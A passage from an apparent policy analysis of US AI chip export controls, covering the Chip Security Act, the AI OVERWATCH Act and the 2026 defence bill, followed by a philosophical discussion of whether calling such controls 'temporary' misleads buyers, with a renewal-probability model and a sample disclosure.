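The exemption makes export restrictions harder to challenge in court. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Xinjiang textile company owned by the Esquel group on its export blacklist, citing forced labour. Esquel sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could argue only that officials had violated a clear limit in the export control statute, which is much harder to prove, and the court thought it unlikely to succeed. A foreign data centre operator that lost access to chips would face the same obstacle.

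People accused of breaking the rules can still have a hearing before the Commerce Department fines them, and the department reports to Congress every year. It often asks for comments on its rules voluntarily, though sometimes only after they have taken effect. But section 1761(h) keeps information about licence applications and enforcement confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The public would therefore struggle to find out how well a chip control was working.

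### Short-lived rules under a permanent law

Rules made under the permanent Act have not always lasted. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had no planned end. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it. A change of government ended the rule, as it had ended exclusion orders in Britain, and did so sooner than any plausible sunset clause would have.

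Rules for China have changed almost as quickly. After its reversal over the H20 chip, the government also loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026. Officials had refused licences to sell the H200 to China by default, but they now judge each application separately. Khawam reports that the new rule limits shipments of each chip to half its American sales. That limit would still allow China nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalents, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

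Restrictions that Congress writes into law are harder to remove. In 1998, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as weapons because it was worried about technology reaching China. Khawam cites this as a precedent for the new chip bills. Presidents could not move the satellites back to the looser commercial rules until Congress changed the law in January 2013. Neither the satellite law nor the Diffusion Rule had an end date, but only the satellite law required a majority in Congress to undo it. Chip buyers would therefore learn more from who can change a control than from whether it has an end date.

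### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a much longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Commerce Department to make exporters of AI data-centre chips use a "chip security mechanism", so that officials could tell whether the chips had been smuggled to China or other barred destinations. If the amendment became law on 1 January 2027, its main deadlines would be as follows.

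| Deadline | What the department must or may do |
|---|---|
| End of July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to require |
| Late September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 January 2028 | Issue the final rule and start requiring the mechanisms |
| 1 January 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032 | Assess possible enhancements and report to Congress |
| Around January 2034 | Last chance to require enhancements from the 2032 assessment |

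The requirement has no end date. After 2032 it would continue without the assessments, which are the part of the law most like a review clause. The assessments would cover only how to improve the mechanisms. The department would have to study costs, effects on performance and new security weaknesses, but not whether the requirement was still worth having.

The text also ties the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law passes. If smugglers learned to defeat those techniques in 2035, the department might need to fall back on its general powers under the 2018 Act or ask Congress for new ones. Honest buyers could then still have to comply with a check that no longer caught smugglers.

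The only exception is a waiver, which the department may grant for any of the requirements if it decides that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It must also find that its other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms, and it must give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The department must assess foreign competition every year, with no end date, and these assessments could supply some of the evidence.

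This waiver allows the tracking requirement to be lifted under certain conditions, but it was designed for American chip makers. If Chinese firms began selling large numbers of good chips without tracking, the United States could waive the requirement so that Nvidia would not lose sales. A data centre in Poland could not trigger the waiver even after obeying every rule for ten years, and neither could the Polish government. The text does not specify how long a waiver would last or what would bring the requirement back.

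#### Limits on what the department can require

Huizenga's amendment is milder than its name suggests, since an exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip. It accepts several kinds of mechanism, including inspections of data centres, location checks, and regular declarations by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The department would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections might give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the word does allow for that.

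Under two clauses, nothing in the amendment directs the department to require features that may hinder a chip's functioning, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The first group includes kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. These clauses are useful to chip owners, but they do not forbid such features. The amendment also does not change the department's other enforcement powers, so a future administration might try to require a kill switch as a condition of an export licence. A clause stating that the department "may not require" a kill switch would give owners more security than an end date, because even a permanent rule is less worrying if nobody can switch off the chip.

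The department could also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. The amendment sets no deadline for deleting these records. None of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States, so most of the owners under surveillance would be foreigners who cannot vote for the legislators deciding whether to continue the surveillance.

#### How the bill changed

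Cotton's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was shorter and stricter. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave companies more time and added the waiver.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What it requires | Location verification | Location verification | A reliable way to detect smuggling |
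| End date | None | None | None |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sections 1761(h) and 1762 apply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Cotton's bill would also have made the department study how to check what chips were being used for and how to alter the functioning of smuggled ones. The June 2026 text omits both topics. Cotton's bill would have obliged the department to require any extra mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the June text provides only that it "may" do so. A March 2026 version quoted by Rehman required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text limited this basic duty to what was consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so a cautious first report could weaken the law before it took effect.

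Almost all of these changes loosened the controls, and none set an end date. This fits the public objections of chip makers, who hardly mentioned duration.

The last row of the table matters most for accountability. The 2025 versions were written as separate laws, so a chip maker could probably have challenged the location rule in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. By June 2026 the text applied section 1762, which rules out an ordinary challenge under that Act. The June text does require the department to publish proposed regulations and consult the public, which the 2018 Act would not normally require. But the department would decide what form most of the consultation took, and a company that thought officials had ignored its evidence would have little chance in court. Section 1761(h) would also allow much of the information about the scheme to stay secret, although the reports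 to Congress would have to be unclassified apart from any annex.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The second bill would restrict sales rather than track chips. Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456) in the U.S. Senate on 30 April 2026. It covers exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to some other countries if the Secretary of State designates them. It would cancel existing licences for advanced AI chips and then impose a "temporary prohibition", under which the Commerce Department would have to refuse every new application within one business day.

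The prohibition would last until 14 days after the department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Among other things, it would have to explain how the United States could win the AI race and assess how many chips China can make. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. Officials could not change the technical thresholds that decide which chips the law covers until 24 months after delivering it. The table shows what would happen if the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

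| Strategy reaches Congress | Temporary prohibition ends | Officials can change the thresholds from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 | 1 March 2029 |
| 1 March 2028 | 15 March 2028 | 1 March 2030 |
| Never | Never | Never |

The length of the prohibition would thus depend on the administration. If it wanted to allow chip sales, it could write the strategy quickly, because the bill lists the topics to cover but gives nobody the power to reject a poor strategy. It could also block sales by leaving the strategy unwritten. An exporter could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to end an unreasonable delay, but the bill would become part of the 2018 Act, so section 1762 would presumably block such a lawsuit.

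Exports might not recover much after the prohibition ended. For each licence, the department would have to certify that the buyer had never supported and would never support the military or intelligence services of a country such as China, even indirectly. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce America's technological lead. Khawam notes that the Defense Department already lists Tencent, one of the most likely Chinese buyers, as a Chinese military company.

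The department would still have to refuse all licences for the most powerful chips, those that score at least 21,000 on the government's measure of processing performance. The H200 scores about 15,800, below this limit, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it. The limit drops to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, and is lower still for some densely packed designs. Companies could therefore keep applying to sell the H200, but not a new chip of the same power.

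This makes the bill gradually stricter. In 2027 the H200 might still be worth buying. By 2032 it would be about eight years old, and the permanent ban would cover nearly every chip that a leading AI company wanted. The temporary part of the bill would apply longest to the least important chips. After the 24 months, officials could raise the limits only if they judged that doing so would not harm national security and a majority of the government's export policy committee agreed.

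No clause in S. 4456 ends the licence requirement or the ban on the strongest chips. The bill names China as a country of concern, so removing it from the list would require a new law, even after a lasting improvement in relations.

The bill would give allies easier access to chips. American cloud companies that met strict security and ownership standards could send chips to most countries without some of the usual licences, as long as they kept control of the chips and kept most of their computing power in the United States. Senator Jim Banks' press release, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), says allies would get access to the best AI while ownership, oversight and strategic leverage "remain permanently with the United States". This is unusually frank, though it refers to American ownership of chips in allied countries, not to how long the ban on sales to China should last. A government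 that hosted these data centres would know from the start that Washington did not plan to give up control, but it might still feel the resentment that CSIS's Harithas expected from countries in the second tier of the Diffusion Rule.

### Who could stop a bad decision

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make officials tell Congress about a proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. Khawam writes that the House version, which differs somewhat from S. 4456, also lets Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The House version copies this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

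Informal pressure has worked better. Before the official notice of an arms sale, the State Department usually gives the relevant committees 20 to 40 days to review it privately. If a senior member objects, the department generally waits until they have settled the dispute. The chip bills don't guarantee a similar custom, and it would not help a foreign chip owner who has no allies on the relevant committee.

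Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to stop the administration from selling China a chip that the law allowed, but the administration could not sell a banned chip unless Congress changed the law first. Members who distrust the president on China therefore have a reason to prefer the outright ban, and to leave out an end date that would hand the decision back to him.

The basic powers in American chip export law are permanent, but officials can replace the rules in a few months. The two bills would make some of the rules nearly as permanent as the powers. Accountability is weaker than the argument for openly permanent authority requires. Congress would receive many reports, though some would stop after a few years. Courts would have a very limited role, and neither bill creates a post like Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Such a reviewer would be easy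 to add to the Chip Security Act, and the Act's assessments of enhancements could continue for as long as the requirement does.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs both bills. Supporters then tried to add both to the yearly defence bill, together with the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to that bill is often the surest way to make the measure law, though members then have little chance to vote on it separately.

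The White House opposed the measures for much of 2026. In 2025, it and Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip bill from the defence package. In mid-July 2026, *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, said that the Senate's main package of amendments would contain all three measures. Beijing quickly denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The White House was still opposed in August, according to Semafor. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

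The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then changed the politics. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China, and returned less than two weeks later. Beijing denies the spying allegation. The woman had worked for Megaspeed, a company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus" for limits on exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December.

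Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Leaders had not published the final text by 4 December but expected to release it within days. Both houses would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

According to Faisal, the negotiated bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China "for at least 18 months", whereas S. 4456 set no limit on that ban. The phrase could mean that the ban expires after 18 months unless Congress renews it. It could also mean that officials may raise the thresholds after 18 months but don't have to, which would be a shorter version of the 24-month freeze in the original bill. Under the first reading, Nvidia could apply to sell the chips again in mid-2028 without any new decision in Washington. Under the second, the ban could last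 for decades if officials chose not to raise the thresholds.

At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Nvidia had previously accepted such software only if it was optional for customers. Cloud companies abroad may now face location checks before the Chip Security Act passes, and an end date in the Act would not end Nvidia's requirement.

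## Whether calling a control temporary misleads people

The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a "temporary prohibition" that ends only after officials finish a report that has no deadline. Britain kept the words "Temporary Provisions" in the title of its terrorism law for 26 years. In both cases officials could use the word without lying, but whether it misled anyone depends on what they expected and what their listeners took them to mean.

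### Lies, misleading statements and broken promises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying: a person lies by stating something they believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. A true statement meant to deceive is therefore not a lie. Philosophers call it misleading, or a *palter*. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had glandular fever for two weeks. Her reply is true but misleading, because she went on a date with him last night. Keeping quiet isn't a lie either, because a lie requires a statement. Some philosophers, such as Sissela Bok, define lying more broadly and count any intentionally deceptive statement as a lie, even a true one.

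People can also mislead without meaning to. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, describes a health official who knows that COVID-19 tests are in short supply. The official truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling, without considering that this will probably mislead people who don't know about the shortage. Saul calls this *negligent misleading*.

Breaking a promise doesn't by itself make someone a liar, as the legal scholars Ayres and Klass point out in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, they explain that a promise can be false when it is made because it usually implies that the speaker intends to keep it. American courts treat a promise made without that intention as fraud. Whether the person later keeps the promise doesn't settle whether it was sincere, because a sincere person may change their mind and an insincere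 one may end up doing what they promised.

### Three officials, one announcement

Suppose three officials, Alice, Ben and Carol, each announce weekly location checks on AI chips in their own countries and call them "a temporary, five-year control". All three governments can renew the checks. Alice expects her country's checks to end because a better customs system will soon replace them. Ben doesn't know whether his country's checks will end. Carol expects routine renewal, but she knows that chip buyers would object to a permanent control.

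Alice is honest, whatever happens in five years. If smuggling surges and her government renews the checks, her forecast will have been wrong, but she will have broken a promise only if she made one. That difference affects what she owes the buyers. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, explains that someone who has merely raised an expectation can warn the people relying on it or compensate them for their losses, while someone who has promised must keep the promise unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification. Alice cannot control a future government, so she would be wise not to promise that the checks will end.

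Ben is honest too, since a five-year term is a reasonable response to not knowing. But he should find out what he can. If his ministry had renewed nine of its last ten temporary rules and he hadn't checked, he could be guilty of negligent misleading. Saul suggests that public officials have a duty to check what they say, which a bartender chatting to a friend may not have.

Carol uses the same words to mislead people. The words accurately describe the length of the first term, so she may not have lied on the traditional definition. But she uses them to make buyers think the checks will probably end, though she doesn't think so herself. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, defines dishonesty as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by stating it or by hinting at it. Carol can't know for certain that the checks will continue, but she knows that she doesn't expect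 them to end, and she gives buyers the impression that she does.

Barber contrasts two views on whether it would be worse for Carol to lie outright. Saul thinks it wouldn't, because the motive and the result are the same. Seana Shiffrin thinks lying does special damage, because people need to be able to rely on the exact meaning of words, for example when they make commitments. Barber agrees with Shiffrin that abusing language is a wrong in its own right, but argues that people can abuse it just as badly by hinting. A hint is easier to deny later, but that doesn't excuse it, just as a shoplifter who can plausibly claim to have forgotten to pay is still a thief. Hinting does seem as bad as lying for chip buyers, who end up with the same false belief either way. But Carol's wording makes her harder to hold to account, since she can always point to the renewal clause.

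*Scanlon's Principle M*, by Lee, reproduces a principle of Scanlon's that comes close to describing what is wrong with Carol's announcement. Under this principle, it is wrong, without special justification, to get people to do something they would otherwise refuse by leading them to expect something in return that one doesn't intend to deliver, when they will foreseeably suffer a significant loss. This applies to a buyer who accepts the checks only because they seem likely to end, but not to one who would have accepted permanent checks, although Carol was dishonest with that buyer too.

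### How long a five-year control lasts

Suppose each term lasts L years and the government renews the control with probability r whenever a term ends. The control is certain to run for one term. It runs for a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. If each renewal is independent of the others, its average duration is

L × (1 + r + r² + …) = L / (1 − r)

A five-year control with a 50% chance of renewal each time lasts ten years on average. With a 90% chance, it lasts fifty.

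| Chance of renewal each time | Average duration | Chance of ending after 5 years | Chance of lasting more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 years | 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 10 years | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 25 years | 20% | 41% |
| 90% | 50 years | 10% | 66% |
| 95% | 100 years | 5% | 81% |

A few very long-lived controls pull these averages up. At 90%, the control has a 52% chance of ending within 35 years.

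The values of r are assumptions. No government has yet had to decide whether to renew a built-in chip control, and the well-known security laws are too biased a sample to estimate r from. Renewals are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces how a public subsidy meant as a local fix for a temporary problem grew until it was extremely difficult to repeal. If chip controls gather supporters in the same way, r will rise over time and the formula will underestimate how long they last. A change of government could lower r.

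If Ben is unsure of r, he should expect the checks to last longer than the formula gives for his average estimate of r. Suppose he thinks r is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The chance of a first renewal is then 70%, and putting 70% into the formula gives about 17 years. But the correct average is 30 years, halfway between the 10 years expected at 50% and the 50 years expected at 90%. If the government renews the checks after five years, that is evidence for the higher figure, and Ben should then expect them to last almost 36 more years on average. He can honestly tell buyers that he doesn't know how long the checks will last, but he shouldn't let them plan on five years.

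These differences could cost buyers a lot of money. Suppose a cloud company gets a one-time discount of $1 million for accepting checks that cost it $100,000 a year. It gains $500,000 if the checks last five years and loses $4 million if they last fifty. If Carol puts r at 90%, she knows the company is probably making a bad deal.

Ayres and Klass think courts should take a promise in a contract to imply at least a 50% chance that the speaker will keep it, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They proposed this standard for contract disputes, not public announcements, but it could help here. If an official promised buyers that a control would end after five years, the standard would require r to be no higher than 50%. Alice could make that promise if she put r at 10%. Carol could not, and neither could Ben, who sees only a 30% chance that the checks will end on time.

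### Could the policy survive if buyers knew?

Bok proposed a "test of publicity" for people considering deceiving others. The University of Arkansas' *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* gives a version for counsellors, who ask how the public would react if it knew what they had done and why. For chip controls, the question is whether buyers would still agree if they knew what officials really expected.

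Alice and Ben pass this test, but Carol fails it if buyers would refuse after learning that she put the chance of renewal at 90%. If they would agree anyway, she didn't need to mislead them. Some buyers may not care, since time limits made little difference in several of the phone-tracking surveys, but Carol can't use that as an excuse without asking them. According to Western Washington University's *Lying*, a review of Bok's book, deceit is a use of power because it prevents people from making an informed choice.

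The idea of a publicity test is much older than Bok. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces it to Immanuel Kant, who thought that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. John Rawls held that principles of justice should not rely on some citizens' ignorance of them to succeed.

Some secrets are legitimate. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafia would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. A chip regulator might similarly need to keep the date of an inspection secret, but it could announce that it inspects data centres without warning, and the inspections would still work. But if Carol announced that she called controls temporary whenever she expected to keep them and thought buyers would otherwise refuse, buyers would stop believing her.

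The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy more boldly. He argued that an action that would be wrong if done openly can sometimes be right if done secretly, and that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. Carol could argue that AI might kill millions of people, that buyers underestimate the danger, and that a little deception is justified to get their cooperation. This is a serious argument if the danger is that great and the checks would really reduce it. But Carol needs buyers to cooperate for decades, and they will notice when the checks are still running after ten years.

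The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises describes Scanlon's example of a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Buyers would likewise stop believing officials who kept renewing temporary controls. They would also doubt honest colleagues like Alice, who would have no easy way to convince them that she was sincere.

Some buyers would realize sooner than others that a "temporary" control may be renewed. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* argues that the effects of a temporary law depend heavily on whether sophisticated actors expect it to be renewed. A large chip maker with lobbyists in the capital would probably plan for renewal from the start, while a small foreign university might take the word "temporary" literally and be misled.

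### A sunset clause is not a forecast

Carol has a good defence, which is that a sunset clause settles who has to act for a control to continue without predicting whether they will, so renewal cannot make the clause false. Similarly, US army funding is limited to two years at a time, and nobody concludes from this that the army will probably disband in two years.

Gersen shows why an end date can matter even when the policy stays the same. Congress could raise military spending by 10% a year with one permanent law, or it could pass a new law every year. Spending would be the same, but with yearly laws, supporters would have to keep winning votes. Alexander Hamilton expected the opposition to use each vote on the army to alert the public to any danger. A chip control that passed ten votes might be more legitimate than one that needed only one, even if everyone had expected it to pass all ten.

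This defence works for an official who tells buyers that a control expires in five years unless the government renews it. It even works for Carol, whose sunset is nominal, if she adds that she expects renewal but that the government will have to justify it each time. It doesn't excuse her if she calls the control "temporary" to reassure buyers that it will end when she doesn't believe it will.

The defence is also weaker for chip buyers than for the citizens Hamilton had in mind. Many buyers are foreigners who may hear the opposition's warnings but cannot vote out the legislators who ignore them.

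The firmware and identity key also stay in the chip after the checks end. A buyer who took "temporary control" to mean that the chip would eventually have no tracking features would be wrong even if the government never renewed the rule. So Alice could mislead buyers too, even if her forecast about the rule is sincere. If she never considered what buyers would conclude about the hardware, she has been negligent.

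The formula above also treats the first lapse as final, although a later government could restart the checks cheaply. If a later government revives the checks after each lapse with probability q, they run for an average total of L / ((1 − r)(1 − q)) years. With r at 10%, Alice's checks would run for an average of 5.6 years if nobody could revive them, and about 11 years if q were 50%, which is again only an assumption.

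### "Permanent" can mislead people too

Controls with no end date often end. The United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, which were of unlimited duration, and the AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months. A control with no end date but a 10% chance of repeal each year lasts ten years on average. Carol's "temporary" control, which has a 90% chance of renewal every five years, lasts 50 years on average.

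People who want a control to last could be harmed by taking "permanent" literally. A weaker state might give up its own weapons programme in return for a permanent limit on a rival's AI, or a chip maker might redesign its products to meet a permanent security rule. An official who called either measure permanent while expecting the next government to repeal it would be misleading them. "No end date" is more accurate, because it describes the law without predicting how long it will last.

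The case for openly permanent authority also depends on safeguards that match a lasting power. An official who announces a "permanent but accountable" authority while expecting the legislature never to fund the promised reviewer is honest only about the permanence. Describing American export control law as "permanent but accountable" would be misleading, since it is permanent but operates with little court review and a lot of secrecy.

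Being open about a power doesn't make it just, either. Kant's test can show that a policy is wrong but not that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, by his reasoning, a more powerful ruler can announce more policies without defeating their purpose. A country that controlled the supply of advanced chips could openly announce harsh, permanent controls, and buyers might have no choice but to accept them.

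Rawls's version is stricter because people must also be able to find out what the rules require of them and whether others are complying. This matters more when the rules are burdensome. A cloud company that has halved its largest training runs needs some assurance that its competitors have done the same. If the regulator publishes nothing about compliance, the company can't tell whether it is contributing to a common effort or being exploited, even if the regulator was frank about how long the controls would last.

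### What an honest disclosure would contain

Under the rules Ayres and Klass propose, people who state the actual probability that they will keep a promise make no further claim about their intentions. An official could do something similar by attaching a short disclosure to the announcement and to every purchase contract. If Carol decided to be honest about her five-year location checks, her disclosure might look like this:

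| What buyers need to know | Carol's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Expected duration | We expect to renew the checks and think they will probably last for decades. We put the chance of renewal after five years at about 90%. |
| End conditions | The checks end after five years unless we renew them. We will not renew them if an independent review finds that they do not help to detect smuggling. |
| Who decides | The trade minister decides, after publishing the review. Foreign owners can comment but have no vote. |
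| Default on expiry | If the minister does nothing, the checks stop and every chip keeps working at full speed. |
| What stays in the chip | The firmware and identity key stay, and owners cannot remove them. A later government could use them again. |

Putting the disclosure in the contract would help prevent what Saul calls *third-party misuse*, in which someone uses another person's careful statement to create a false belief. A reseller might otherwise quote the word "temporary" and leave out the rest.

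Buyers could hold Carol to some of these entries. Independent engineers could test what a chip does when the checks stop, and a contract could entitle buyers to compensation if the chip slowed down. The expected duration is a judgement, so a less honest official could give a low figure. To discourage this, a government could publish an estimate for every temporary rule and later compare the estimates with what happened. If officials gave ten rules a 20% chance of renewal and the government renewed eight of them, buyers would know not to trust the next estimate.

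The first chip controls would have no such record, so an official in Ben's position should give a range and explain how uncertain it is. The government should also publish a new disclosure at every renewal, because each renewal is a reason to expect more renewals, and because some chip owners by then will have bought their chips second-hand and never seen the original disclosure.
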